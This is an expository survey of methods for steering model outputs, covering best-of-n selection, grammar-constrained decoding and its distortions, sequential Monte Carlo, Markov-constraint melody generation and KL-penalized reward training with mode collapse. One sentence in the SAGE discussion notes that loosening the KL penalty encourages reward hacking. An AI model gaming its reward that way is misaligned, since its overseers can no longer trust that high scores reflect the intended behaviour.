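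Prompting and selection work well together. If a prompt yields a minor tune 70% of the time, generating two candidates raises the chance of getting at least one minor tune to 91%, and generating three raises it to 97%. Without the prompt, ten candidates reach only 89%. But choosing at random among the minor candidates preserves the prompted model's proportions, so if the prompt has made nearly all minor tunes slow, nearly all the chosen tunes will be slow too.

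### What selection cannot supply

Best-of-n can only return something the model has drawn. The word "Vampire", for example, is so rare in GPT-2's short samples that a set of 100 candidates would include it less than 1% of the time. Huang and colleagues proved a related limit for any method that uses only samples, their probabilities and an imperfect scorer. The less often the original model produces good outputs, the further such a method can fall short, and more computation can't remove that shortfall.

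A model may also be capable of good outputs but produce nearly the same one every time, as post-trained models often do, so generating more candidates adds little choice. *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) gets more varied candidates by changing the prompt between attempts. Rewording the question hardly helped, since the model kept answering in much the same way. Adding a different relevant idea each time gave the largest gains from best-of-n, while adding loosely related ideas made the individual answers worse.

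## Can a hard constraint be enforced without distorting everything else?

Best-of-n returns an unsuitable output whenever none of its candidates passes the test. That rules it out for someone who needs every melody to end on a particular note, or for a program that sends a model's output straight to a database. Methods that enforce a requirement during generation can guarantee it, but they may also change the relative probabilities of the outputs that meet it. The conditional target keeps those relative probabilities and is the smallest change that enforces the requirement, so distortion here means any departure from that target.

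### Ending a melody on the right note

A Markov chain generates each note based only on the notes before it, so it can't take a particular ending into account.

| From | To A | To B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A user wants three notes that start on A and end on B, which leaves only AAB and ABB. Starting from A, the unconstrained chain produces AAB with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and ABB with probability 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. Conditioning on the final B therefore gives AAB with probability 0.09/0.14, or 64%, and ABB with probability 36%. Sampling the second note from the chain and then forcing the third to be B gives AAB 90% of the time. Satisfying the request requires a KL divergence from the chain of at least −ln 0.14 = 1.97 nats, which conditioning achieves. Forcing the last note adds another 0.18 nats without satisfying the request any better.

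Forcing goes wrong because the chain chooses the second note without regard to how hard the ending will then be. A backward pass supplies that information. Let b(x) be the probability that the chain, now on note x, will end on B. At the last position, b is 1 for B and 0 for A. One position earlier it is 0.1 for A and 0.5 for B, straight from the table. At the start it is

0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.14.

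To generate a melody, the program multiplies the probability of each possible next note by that note's b and rescales. The second note is then A with probability 0.9 × 0.1/0.14 = 64%, exactly as in the conditional target.

The method needs little computation even for long melodies. With 32 notes and the same start and end, there are more than a billion possible melodies, but the backward pass needs only about 120 multiplications because it pools all melodies that have reached the same note at the same position. Requiring a final B barely changes the probabilities of notes well before the end. One step before the end, a B is five times as likely as an A to lead to a final B, but five steps before the end, it is only 6% more likely.

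### Models with a longer memory

François Pachet and Pierre Roy introduced Markov constraints in 2011, treating the style and the user's requirements as one constraint problem. Later work used the backward pass, a form of belief propagation, to draw exact samples from chains in which each note depends only on the previous one. *Exact Regular-Constrained Variable-Order Markov Generation via Sparse Context-State Belief Propagation* (Pachet, 2026) extends this to models in which a note can depend on several previous notes.

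These methods handle any requirement that a finite automaton can check. A finite automaton reads a sequence one symbol at a time and is in one of a fixed number of states at each step. To forbid two Bs in a row, it needs three states: the last note was a B, the last note was not a B, or the rule has been broken. The backward pass then runs over pairs of a note and an automaton state. Automata can also require a particular note at a given position or forbid long passages copied from the corpus.

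A variable-order model finds the longest stretch of recent notes that also occurs in the corpus and picks one of the notes that followed it there. In Pachet's example, notes are written as numbers, the melody so far is 0, 1, and the user wants two more notes, ending on 4. In the corpus, 0, 1 is followed by 2 in 10 cases and by 3 in 11. The next note after 1, 2 is always 4, but after 1, 3 it is 4 in only one of the 11 cases. The corpus also contains 1,000 copies of 6, 2, 5 and 1,000 of 6, 3, 4. A backward pass with a one-note memory counts every 2 and every 3 in the corpus, whatever came before it, so it gives 4 a probability of about 1% after 2 and 99% after 3.

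| Method | Next note is 2 | Next note is 3 |
|---|---|---|
| No look-ahead | 48% | 52% |
| Look-ahead with a one-note memory | 1% | 99% |
| Look-ahead with the model's own memory | 91% | 9% |

The last row is the conditional target. Looking ahead with the wrong memory is much worse here than not looking ahead at all.

An exact backward pass must distinguish every context that the model does. A memory of six notes over 25 pitches allows 244 million contexts, but Pachet includes only those that occur in the corpus. Bach's Prelude in C, with 592 notes, contains 3,587 contexts of up to six notes. Pachet asked for 32-note melodies that end on C and never repeat five notes in a row from the piece. The backward pass took less than a tenth of a second, each melody took less than half a millisecond, and every melody met both requirements.

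The ban on copying conflicts with the style, though. With a one-note memory, 0.7% of the model's unconstrained melodies meet both requirements, and the smallest possible change to its distribution is 5.0 nats. With a two-note memory, about three in a billion do, and the smallest change is 19.6 nats. With three or more notes, none do, so there is no conditional target. Pachet's program therefore switches to a shorter memory whenever a longer one leaves no way to meet the request. In the six-note version, about 97% of the notes came from a two-note memory. The melodies still meet both requirements, but they no longer follow the conditional target of any single fixed model.

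### What masking leaves out

Programs that use a language model to write database queries or function calls need text in a strict format. The standard method, grammar-constrained decoding, sets the probability of any token that would make a valid text impossible to zero before each draw and rescales the other probabilities. The finished text always follows the grammar, provided the model completes it before reaching its length limit.

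Masking has the same flaw as forcing the last note. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with a model that writes five random bits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. The grammar accepts 00000 and any string that begins with 1, so 17 of the 32 possible strings are valid. These are equally likely under the model, so the conditional target gives each a probability of 1/17. Under masking, the first bit is still 0 half the time, because 0 can lead to a valid string. After that the mask allows only zeros, so 00000 has a probability of 1/2. Masking moves the distribution 1.39 nats from the model's own, when 0.63 nats would be enough to satisfy the grammar.

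The missing factor is the chance that the model would complete a text validly if left alone. Call this c(s) for a text s. The exact probability of the next token t is

p(t | s, valid) = p(t | s) × c(st) / c(s),

where st is the text with t added. In the example, c is 1/16 after a first 0 and 1 after a first 1, which gives the correct odds of 1 to 16. Masking in effect replaces c with 1 for any token that leaves a valid continuation, however improbable. If c is the same for all permitted tokens, masking causes no distortion. When the whole answer is a single token, such as "yes" or "no", masking is exact.

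The flaw also appears when constraints apply to ordinary prose. In *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs*, Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023) asked a model to continue "The Fed says" without using any word longer than five letters. Masking produced fragments such as "mortg" and "infl", because they break the rule only once more letters are added.

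*AdapTrack* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from programming, in which a model has to write code that computes the rank of a matrix with version 2.0 of the software library PyTorch. The model gives a probability of 57% to the old function name, matrix_rank, which this version no longer has. It gives 19% to the correct name, linalg.matrix_rank, and 0.2% to an unrelated function, matrix_power. The mask has to allow "matrix" as a first token because some valid names begin that way. When it then blocks "rank", almost the only option left is "power". Masking therefore produces matrix_power 58% of the time and the correct name 20% of the time, though the unmasked model gives the correct name almost a hundred times the probability of matrix_power.

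The backward pass can't compute c for a language model. It works for a Markov chain because all melodies that have reached the same context have the same probabilities for what follows, so they can be handled together. In a language model, each token's probability depends on the whole preceding text, so an exact answer would require following every possible continuation. Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025) note in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* that exact sampling is generally intractable even when drawing from the model and checking a finished text are both easy.

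A program can measure the distortion of a finished text, however. If the mask leaves a share m of the probability at each step, masking produces a valid text x with probability

p(x) / (m₁ × m₂ × … × mₙ).

For 00000 the shares are 1, 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 and 1/2, so rescaling raises its probability from 1/32 to 1/2. For a string that begins with 1, every share is 1. The product of the shares is the correct weight for undoing the distortion. The program already computes the shares to rescale, so it can record their product with almost no extra computation.

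### Learning from dead ends

Adaptive sampling with approximate expected futures (ASAp), a 2024 method, initially estimates c as 1 everywhere. After each output, it lowers its estimates to account for the probability the mask removed along the way, then uses them for the next output. If its first five-bit string is 00000, its estimate of c after a first 0 drops to the correct value, 1/16, and every later string has the right probability. But if the first string begins with 1, that estimate stays at 1, and the next string is again 00000 half the time.

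A realistic grammar has far too many branches to explore. Unvisited branches keep their estimate of 1, so probability moves from known dead ends to unknown ones. According to Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues, ASAp can need thousands of samples before it starts to converge. In their test with database scripts, 100 samples from ASAp were further from the target than samples from plain masking.

AdapTrack uses the same estimates but applies them to the output it is still writing, by going back to an earlier token. Suppose its first bit is 0. When it finds that the mask blocks half the probability at the next step, it lowers c from 1 to 1/2, and the corrected probability of a first 0 falls from 1/2 to 1/3. It keeps the 0 with probability (1/3)/(1/2) = 2/3 and otherwise goes back and writes 1. The next three steps reduce the corrected probability to 1/5, 1/9 and 1/17, with the same kind of draw each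 time. The chance that 00000 survives is

1/2 × 2/3 × 3/5 × 5/9 × 9/17 = 1/17,

which is exact on the first attempt. In the PyTorch example, the corrected probability of "matrix" drops from 60% to 0.55%, so the program abandons it about 99 times in 100.

The guarantee is weaker in general. Li and colleagues prove that the texts explored during generation keep their correct relative probabilities, but branches the program has not examined still count as if all their continuations were valid. In their tests, going back required an average of 20% to 60% more model calls than masking. Going back at most two to eight tokens gave most of the benefit.

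### Revising a finished text

Another approach starts from a complete text produced by masking and revises it repeatedly. This is a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo, in which a random walk moves between complete texts and visits each in proportion to its target probability. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues cut the current text at a random point, write a new ending with masking, and then decide at random whether to keep the new version. In their simplest variant, the program writes a completely new text each time and accepts it with probability

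min(1, weight of new text / weight of current text),

where the weight is the product of the shares m.

In the five-bit example, 00000 has a weight of 1/16 and all other valid strings have a weight of 1. The program always accepts a move away from 00000 but accepts a move to it only one time in 16.

| Revisions | Probability of 00000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 27% |
| 2 | 16% |
| 5 | 6.9% |
| 10 | 5.9% |
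| Conditional target | 5.9% |

Every intermediate text is valid, so the user can stop at any time. More revisions never make the distribution worse, but each one requires another masked text, or part of one.

On 15 problems with formulas about strings of bits, ten revisions brought the output closer to the target than either masking or ten rounds of ASAp. Starting from scratch each time, which keeps nothing from the previous text, worked better than changing only the ending, probably because a new ending can't correct a bad early token. The scores contain an unknown constant for each problem, so they are better evidence of which method came closer than of how many times closer it came.

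### Following many drafts at once

Sequential Monte Carlo keeps several drafts, called particles, and corrects their proportions as they grow. Lew and colleagues applied it to language models, and Loula and colleagues developed it for code and other structured text. The program repeats three steps:

1. Extend each draft by one token, using the mask.
2. Multiply the draft's weight by m, the share of probability that the mask left at that step.
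3. Draw a new set of drafts from the old ones in proportion to their weights, so that some disappear and others continue in several copies, and make the weights equal again.

Of 340 drafts of the five-bit string, about 170 begin with 0. At the second bit, the mask removes half the probability for these drafts and none for the others, so resampling leaves about 113 that begin with 0. Over the next three bits, the number falls to 68, 38 and 20, which is 1/17 of the total.

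The program could also write ten complete strings with masking and then draw one according to the weights, without resampling at every step. It would return the string 00000 in 7.2% of runs, fairly close to the correct 5.9%. With two strings the figure is 28%, and with one string the method is the same as masking alone. But Loula and colleagues point out that the number of texts needed for a good approximation grows exponentially with the KL divergence between the target and the distribution that proposes the texts. Resampling during generation reduces this problem by shifting computation to promising drafts early. On three of their four tasks, it did at least as well as reweighting complete texts while using a tenth as many drafts.

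The system can also run checks on the drafts that would be too slow to run on every possible token. When writing a data analysis program, for example, it can run each unfinished draft on a test case and drop those that crash. The extra checks rarely took more than about 30 milliseconds per token, not counting the computation needed to run several drafts.

Some requirements can't be checked until the text is finished. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) trains a function to estimate how well each unfinished draft is likely to turn out, such as whether a half-written book review will be positive. If this function were exact, it would play the same role as b in the backward pass. If it is inaccurate, the final weights still correct the result, but the program needs more drafts.

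Developers can also use the drafts just to meet a requirement. McCurdy, Vigly and colleagues (2026), in *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo*, made small models use particular constructions, such as "enjoy" followed by a verb in "-ing", in conversations with learners of English. For a model with 0.5 billion parameters, the success rate, as judged by GPT-5-nano, rose from 58% to 98%. The program always returns the draft with the highest weight, so its replies are not random draws from the conditional target. That hardly matters to a learner who needs one good example, but it could matter to a school that wants thousands of varied ones.

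### A learned correction

All these repairs repeat at least part of their work for every new request. SHIM, the method of Özgü and colleagues, instead learns an estimate of c once for each grammar and model. They draw 1,000 texts from the unconstrained model and note which are valid. For every token in these texts, they record information the masking software already tracks: the position in the grammar, the position within an unfinished word, and the token itself. They then train a small statistical model to predict from these features whether the finished text will be valid. During generation, the program multiplies each permitted token's probability by this prediction and rescales the results.

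SHIM was tested on 14 grammars for bit formulas with a 7-billion-parameter language model. The divergences in the table are D(target‖method), estimated from the valid texts among 1,000 samples.

| Method | Average KL divergence | Closer than masking on | Seconds per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | 0.165 | – | 2.97 |
| ASAp | 0.351 | 3 of 14 grammars | 16.62 |
| SHIM, small neural network | 0.035 | 11 of 14 | 3.64 |
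| SHIM, logistic regression | 0.038 | 12 of 14 | 2.52 |
| SHIM, next token only | 0.129 | 7 of 14 | 2.45 |

The two full versions reduce the average divergence by a factor of four to five and take at most 1.25 times as long as masking. Logistic regression, a simple weighted formula, makes generation faster than masking, probably because the program less often reaches positions that force a long detour. ASAp might have done better with more than the 100 samples it had per grammar. The times for SHIM exclude the time spent on the 1,000 training texts, which is worthwhile only if many requests use the same grammar.

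SHIM is less reliable where its features miss something important. It treats two texts alike if they have reached the same position in the grammar, even if the model would continue them very differently. This is a milder form of the mistake made by the look-ahead with a one-note memory. In a test on four database queries, logistic regression came closer to the target than masking on three. On the fourth, which combines two tables, it was further away, with a divergence of 0.375 compared with 0.251 for masking.

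A constraint that the model rarely satisfies is probably a harder problem. In the earlier test with database scripts, only 2 of 500 unconstrained samples followed the grammar. At that rate, 1,000 training texts would contain about four valid examples, too few to learn much from. A developer could collect more texts, but would then wait as long as with rejection sampling.

SHIM's clearest advantage over methods that correct each text separately is speed. In a small pilot by Özgü and colleagues, the Markov chain Monte Carlo method took between 2.4 and 20 times as long as SHIM per valid text. The rejection method of Parys and colleagues, which records dead ends, took about four times as long as SHIM to return its first valid text. However, the rejection method guarantees that accepted texts follow the conditional target exactly, and the Monte Carlo method guarantees that they approach it with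 more revisions. SHIM has neither guarantee, and its error stays the same however long it runs.

### Filling in a text in any order

Diffusion language models start with a row of blanks and fill in several positions at each step, so there is no single next token to mask. The model predicts a separate distribution for every position. Dang and Ermon (2026), in *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata*, show why checking each position separately isn't enough. Both "1." and ".1" are valid numbers, so a decimal point is acceptable in either position, but sampling the positions separately can produce "..", which isn't a number.

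Suppose a text has two positions, each "1" or "." with equal probability, and a constraint requires at least one "1". Conditioning on the constraint gives "11", "1." and ".1" a probability of 1/3 each, but masking disallowed tokens from left to right gives ".1" a probability of 1/2. Dang and Ermon get the exact probabilities with a backward pass over a finite automaton, which works because the predictions for different positions within a step don't depend on one another. They also cut the number of consecutive operations from the length of the text to roughly its logarithm by repeatedly splitting the text in half and processing the halves in parallel.

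This makes each step exact but not the finished text, because the model's later predictions depend on the tokens it has already filled in, while the backward pass uses only its current predictions for the blanks. Sampling the whole text exactly is still intractable. The method still improved accuracy on a test of function calls with a 7-billion-parameter model, from 63.9% to 71.5% when the program always chose the most probable valid text, and from 22.3% to 69.0% when it drew at random. It added less than 5% to the running time.

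For both music and text, therefore, an exact answer can be computed efficiently when a small automaton can express the requirement and the model's predictions have a simple structure, such as a short memory or independent positions. An ordinary language model has neither of these structures, so developers have to choose between an approximation and rejection sampling, which takes an unpredictable amount of time.

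### Does the distortion harm results?

Li and colleagues measured how much masking reduces accuracy in code generation. They collected 1,000 places in real programs where the correct completion was the new, longer name of a function in TensorFlow, another software library. They also used two standard sets of programming problems, HumanEval and MBPP. The table shows the share of correct answers from one model, Qwen2.5 Coder 7B, with one attempt per problem.

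| Task | No constraint | Masking | AdapTrack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow functions in real code | 21.7% | 35.6% | 49.3% |
| HumanEval | 65.4% | 64.2% | 69.2% |
| MBPP | 66.9% | 66.7% | 70.8% |

In the TensorFlow test, masking helps a lot despite its distortion, and removing the distortion helps about as much again. These cases favour AdapTrack because the old and new names start differently, as in the PyTorch example. On ordinary problems, the gain over masking is about 4 to 5 percentage points for this model, but for another model it is less than one point on HumanEval. Masking can do slightly worse than no constraint, partly because the software that checks the code sometimes rejects correct programs.

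The effect was smaller in the tests by Loula and colleagues, which covered database queries, data analysis, robot planning goals and molecules. Correcting the weights improved accuracy a little on some tasks and made no significant difference on the others. Running or simulating the drafts generally helped more. Loula and colleagues suggest that masking may distort such structured text less than ordinary prose. That fits the role of c, because a precise prompt already makes most of the model's outputs valid, so c is close to 1 for most permitted tokens and there is little to correct.

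For some uses, the whole distribution matters more than any single answer. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues generated test files to find bugs in SQLite, a database program. They gave 100 files from each method to a tool that makes thousands of variations, and measured the share of SQLite's branches that had run after an hour. Files from masking reached 28.3%, those from ASAp 29.9%, and those from the best Markov chain Monte Carlo variant 33.7%. But the Monte Carlo variants closest to the conditional target reached slightly fewer branches than the others. The best variant mostly rewrote parts of the text where the model was uncertain, which may have produced more useful variations of the same file.

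## Can control be trained in without losing variety?

Masks, drafts and learned corrections are applied during generation, and most must be applied again for every text. Developers can instead train the model further until its ordinary samples meet the request. A folk-tune model trained to produce only minor-key tunes doesn't need extra candidates or look-ahead, but it may also learn to repeat the same few tunes.

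### Reward training with a KL penalty

In reinforcement learning, a program samples outputs from the model, gives each one a numerical reward, and adjusts the network so that outputs with above-average rewards become more likely. The reward can come from a program that checks answers or from a reward model. Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the base model, so training maximizes

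J(q) = (average reward under q) − β D(q‖p),

where q is the model in training, p is the base model and β is the weight of the penalty.

The best possible q is a tilted distribution, p_β(x) = p(x) e^(r(x)/β) / Z, where r(x) is the reward. Putting this into the formula for the KL divergence gives

D(q‖p_β) = ln Z − J(q)/β.

Z doesn't depend on q, so J is highest when the divergence is zero, which happens when q equals p_β. As Dymetman stresses, reward training with a KL penalty therefore amounts to matching an implicit target distribution.

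Suppose the reward is 1 for a minor tune and 0 for a major one. If training fully succeeds, 40% of the tunes are minor at β = 1, 65% at β = 0.5 and 97% at β = 0.2. At every setting, four in five minor tunes are slow, as in the corpus.

The right β depends on the base rate. Dymetman calculates that reaching a share of 90% requires a β of 0.23 if the base rate is 10% and 0.45 if it is 50%. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, the first project to train language models on human feedback set a target for the KL divergence instead of choosing β directly, and let a controller raise or lower β by at most 2% at a time.

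### Training towards a chosen distribution

Khalifa and colleagues first define the distribution they want, either the conditional target or a tilted distribution, and then train a model to match it. If a tilt is needed, they find its strength by reweighting samples from the base model until the weighted averages meet the requirement.

Nobody can sample directly from such a target, but a program can compute the target probability of any given text, up to a constant. During training, the program draws texts from a stand-in model, which is initially the base model. It divides each text's target probability by its probability under the stand-in, and makes the text more likely in the trained model in proportion to the result. For a rare word such as "Vampire", nearly all the early samples contribute nothing to training. The program therefore replaces the stand-in with the trained model whenever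 the trained model gets closer to the target, which makes useful samples more common.

This procedure minimizes D(target‖model), the direction in which omissions are expensive, whereas reward training minimizes D(model‖target), in which they are cheap.

They tested the method on GPT-2 with 17 pointwise requirements. Nine were single words, four were lists of words on a topic, and four were classifier labels such as "very positive" or "clickbait". They compared it with three kinds of reward training:

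- One rewarded only meeting the requirement.
- One used the text's target probability as its reward.
- One, by Ziegler and colleagues, combined the reward for meeting the requirement with a KL penalty.

In their samples for "very positive", using the target probability as the reward produced the same sentence all 10,000 times, "Thank you for supporting the journalism that our community needs!" The average of that reward is highest when the model always writes the single most probable acceptable text. With a KL penalty, two sentences made up 80% of the output, this one appearing 4,418 times and another 3,560 times. Without a penalty, the texts differed but were full of phrases such as "performance performance performance". Each of the listed examples from the method of Khalifa and colleagues appeared once.

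Across the 17 tasks, their method came closest to the target and had the best diversity scores overall, but the KL-penalized method met the requirements slightly more often. Their method's average success rate was below 100% but still rising when they stopped training after 30,000 steps.

They then changed the proportions in the biographies that GPT-2 wrote after further training on Wikipedia.

| Requirement | Target | Before | After |
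|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 50% | 7.4% | 36.7% |
| Four fields at once: science | 40% | 1.5% | 20.1% |
| art | 40% | 10.9% | 31.6% |
| business | 10% | 10.9% | 10.2% |
| sports | 10% | 19.5% | 11.9% |
| Only scientists, half of them women: science | 100% | 1.2% | 74.7% |
| women | 50% | 7.4% | 28.8% |

The figure for women is 36.7% in the table and 35.6% in the text. Either way, the share rose about fivefold but remained well short of the target of half. To reach that target, the odds that a biography was about a woman needed to grow by a factor of 12.5, but they grew by a factor of about 7. The tilted distribution would have met the target, so the shortfall comes from training a network to imitate it. Reducing common attributes worked better than increasing rare ones.

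### Why a weak penalty can lead to a few outputs

Mode collapse happens when a model's outputs concentrate on a few of the many acceptable ones. Reward alone does nothing to prevent it, because a yes-or-no reward for tunes in a minor key gives a model that repeats one such tune the same perfect score as a model that produces the full range of them.

Small differences in reward reduce variety further because they compound. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to maximizing average reward and calls the usual explanations, too little exploration or too weak a penalty, incomplete. In its idealized account of training, the logarithm of the ratio between two outcomes' probabilities changes linearly. If two tunes start out equally likely and a small difference in reward adds 0.1 to this logarithm each round, the better tune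 is 2.7 times as likely after 10 rounds and 22,000 times as likely after 100.

A KL penalty should solve the problem for yes-or-no rewards. Dymetman proves that the tilted distribution approaches the conditional target as β goes to zero. For the folk tunes, the divergence of the conditional target from the tilted distribution is ln(1 + 4e^(−1/β)), which is only 0.03 nats at β = 0.2.

In practice, the network may be unable to represent the conditional target. To sample from it, a language model has to compute at every token how likely each continuation is to produce a valid text, which masking ignores. Repeating a single valid text is much easier, because the model only has to learn one next token at each position. Dymetman argues that when the network can't represent the conditional target, a weak penalty drives training towards such repetition.

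In the folk tune example, suppose that training can reach only two models. The first generates 98% minor tunes, in the same proportions as in the corpus, and 2% major ones. The second repeats one minor tune. The first diverges from the corpus by 1.48 nats and the second by 6.91 nats.

| β | Varied model, 0.98 − 1.48β | Repetitive model, 1 − 6.91β |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.965 | 0.931 |
| 0.001 | 0.979 | 0.993 |

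The varied model scores higher at β = 0.01, but the repetitive one scores higher at β = 0.001 because the penalty is then too small to outweigh two percentage points of accuracy. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) describes 0.001 as a commonly used value.

Dymetman demonstrates the effect with sequences of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence is valid if its first and last symbols are the same, so 9 of the 27 sequences are valid. The base model produces a valid one 35% of the time. In the model being trained, the third symbol can depend only on the second, so the model can't use the first symbol to generate a matching third. With so few sequences, a computer can calculate every quantity exactly.

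| β | Entropy, in nats | Share of the most common sequence, 000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.52 | 37% |
| 0.2 | 1.10 | 63% |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 97% |
| 0.05 | 0.06 | 99.3% |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 99.6% |

As β falls, the share of valid sequences rises to nearly 100%, but entropy falls from about 3.1 nats, equivalent to 22 equally likely sequences, to 0.04 nats, barely more varied than a single sequence. The conditional target has an entropy of about 2.0 nats. At small β, 67% of the trained model's probability would have to move to match the conditional target, compared with only 37% for the best model of this restricted kind that Dymetman found.

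The comparison is a little unfair to reward training. Dymetman also computed the restricted model that minimizes D(target‖model), as Khalifa and colleagues' method would, and only 39% of its sequences are valid, hardly better than the base model. A network this limited has to give up either accuracy or variety, depending on the training objective.

Large language models are far less limited, so the toy result is weak evidence of how large the effect is in practice. But training can collapse even when the network can represent the conditional target. This happened at small β when Dymetman let the third symbol depend on both earlier ones. Starting from a model trained with a moderate β made collapse much less of a problem. Gradually weakening the penalty may therefore preserve more variety than starting with a weak one.

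### Collapse in the target itself

Dymetman's argument concerns models that miss their target. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the target can be narrow too. For two outputs x₁ and x₂, the tilted distribution gives

ln( p_β(x₁) / p_β(x₂) ) = ln( p(x₁) / p(x₂) ) + ( r(x₁) − r(x₂) ) / β.

If the base model produces two outputs equally often and their rewards differ by 0.1, a β of 0.001 makes the higher-scoring one e^100 times as likely, or more than 10^43. Real reward models give graded scores, so gaps of this size can easily arise for reasons unrelated to the request.

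Suppose a reward model for minor tunes slightly prefers fast ones. It gives 1.0 to fast minor tunes, 0.9 to slow minor tunes and 0 to major tunes. If training works perfectly, it produces these shares.

| β | Minor tunes | Fast tunes among the minor ones |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 39% | 22% |
| 0.2 | 96% | 29% |
| 0.1 | nearly 100% | 40% |
| 0.05 | nearly 100% | 65% |
| 0.01 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

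Slow minor tunes, which make up four fifths of the minor tunes in the corpus, almost disappear at β = 0.01. At β = 0.2, the listener gets a minor tune 96% of the time, and the tempo changes only slightly. The KL penalty works well here because the reward gap for key is ten times the gap for tempo, so β can be low enough to control key but high enough to leave tempo mostly unchanged. When the incidental gaps are as large as the intended one, no β can control the intended attribute without also shifting the others.

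If two outputs have the same reward, the second term in the formula is zero and they keep their original ratio at every β. GX-Chen and colleagues regard this as another cause of collapse, because a correct answer that the base model seldom gives stays rare. But a user who wants to match a corpus needs the ratio to be kept. If slow minor tunes outnumber fast ones by four to one in the corpus, they should do so in the output too. An uneven distribution therefore counts as collapse only if the user wants equal coverage instead of the corpus's proportions.

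In a small experiment, researchers trained a language model with 3 billion parameters to give a random whole number, either 1 or 2. Both answers earned a reward of 1 and anything else earned 0. They varied β from run to run, but with ordinary rewards, all but one run ended with the model giving only one of the two numbers, usually 1, which the base model favoured. The formula alone may not explain this, because the optimum it defines keeps the base model's ratio of ones to twos. Unless the base model almost never wrote 2, something in the training process must have removed the remaining twos. Chance is a plausible cause, because once random sampling has made one answer rare, the model seldom produces it and training seldom reinforces it.

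### Rescaling the rewards

GX-Chen and colleagues propose choosing the rewards so that the target is varied. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), first picks the most probable good output under the base model, z. It then replaces the reward of every output y that scores above a chosen threshold with

r(z) + β ln( p(z) / p(y) ).

This bonus for rarity exactly cancels the base model's preferences, so all good outputs become equally likely. If the program treats slow and fast minor tunes as two outputs, the fast ones get a bonus of β ln 4, and each kind makes up half of the minor tunes.

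In the two-number test, the model learned in many runs to give each number about half the time while keeping the correct format. GX-Chen and colleagues also trained a small chat model on real user requests. GRPO and RLOO in the table are two common forms of reinforcement learning.

| Training | Score from a separate reward model | Functionally different answers | Diversity of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
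| None | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| MARA | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA, reversed penalty | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

MARA improved the score without reducing the number of functionally different answers. The standard version produced slightly more of them, but with standard errors of about 0.25, that lead could be due to chance. Answers were no more diverse in meaning than after ordinary training, and less diverse than the untrained model's. In two drug-design tasks, MARA found about 4% more unique high-scoring molecules at the lower of two quality thresholds, while broader measures of chemical variety hardly changed.

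Equal coverage also differs from the conditional target. A half-and-half mixture of slow and fast minor tunes is 0.22 nats away from it. MARA also discards the base model's relative probabilities among outputs that pass the threshold. An awkward text that passes gets the same target probability as a natural one, so the reward has to capture everything that makes a text good. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes a related remedy, dividing each outcome's reward by its current probability under the model. Probabilities then follow rewards, and a KL penalty can pull them partway back towards the base model.

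The reversed penalty in the last row of the table is D(p‖q) instead of D(q‖p). Khalifa and colleagues reverse something different, the direction in which they measure the distance to the target. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that reversing the penalty produces a different target, which can also be narrow. Changing the divergence can still help in practice. In *The Choice of Divergence* (Li and colleagues, 2026), training that keeps referring back to samples from the initial model improved results on mathematics and database queries, with one attempt and with several.

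### Does a KL penalty prevent collapse?

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) offers a proof that control can be trained in without losing variety. Training tilts the base model's distribution by multiplying every probability by a positive factor, so if the base model gives every output some probability, the trained model does too. The paper concludes that the trained model cannot collapse onto a few outputs.

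The KL penalty keeps every output possible, but it can still let some become extremely rare. With a reward gap of 0.1 and β = 0.001, the worse of two outputs that were equally likely before training ends up with a probability below 10^−43, so in practice it would almost certainly never appear. In the experiments of Khalifa and colleagues, the model that wrote two sentences 80% of the time was trained with a KL penalty throughout.

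*Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) makes a weaker claim that is easier to defend, which is that the penalty limits the loss of entropy and so mitigates collapse. This can hold if β is large enough relative to the reward gaps. The paper trains image generators with a β of 0.01 and image editors with 0.02. With β = 0.01, a reward gap of 0.1 still favours the better output by a factor of 22,000, compared with only 2.7 when β = 0.1.

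A stronger penalty for moving away from the base model doesn't always mean more variety, because it also holds the model to the few solutions the base model usually finds. *SAGE* (2026), a study of training on problems with checkable answers, reviews methods that weaken, replace or remove the penalty, and notes that they can increase the number of problems a model solves when given many attempts. But it adds that loosening the penalty often makes training unstable, encourages reward hacking or lowers accuracy on a single attempt.

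### Training a model towards one side

After mode collapse, a user might still get the missing outputs by asking for them, as long as training hasn't also damaged steerability. Controlled experiments by Dierking and colleagues (see the section on prompts) show how large that damage can be. They used questions on which reasonable people differ.

The 2,953 questions are about everyday decisions, and each offers two actions that express opposite ends of a cultural value. One asks whether to plan a trip in detail or leave it flexible. For each of six values, including individualism against collectivism, the researchers trained one copy of a model towards each end, which makes twelve runs per model and method. They kept all the questions about work and family, and a third of the rest, for testing.

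A question counts as steerable only if the model chooses the matching answer both when told to follow one view and when told to follow the other. A model that always gives the same answer therefore scores zero. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 after training on the preferred answers alone, and again after a second round of training described below.

| Measure, on test questions | Before | After one-sided training | After recognition training |
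|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers the trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Steerable to both sides | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
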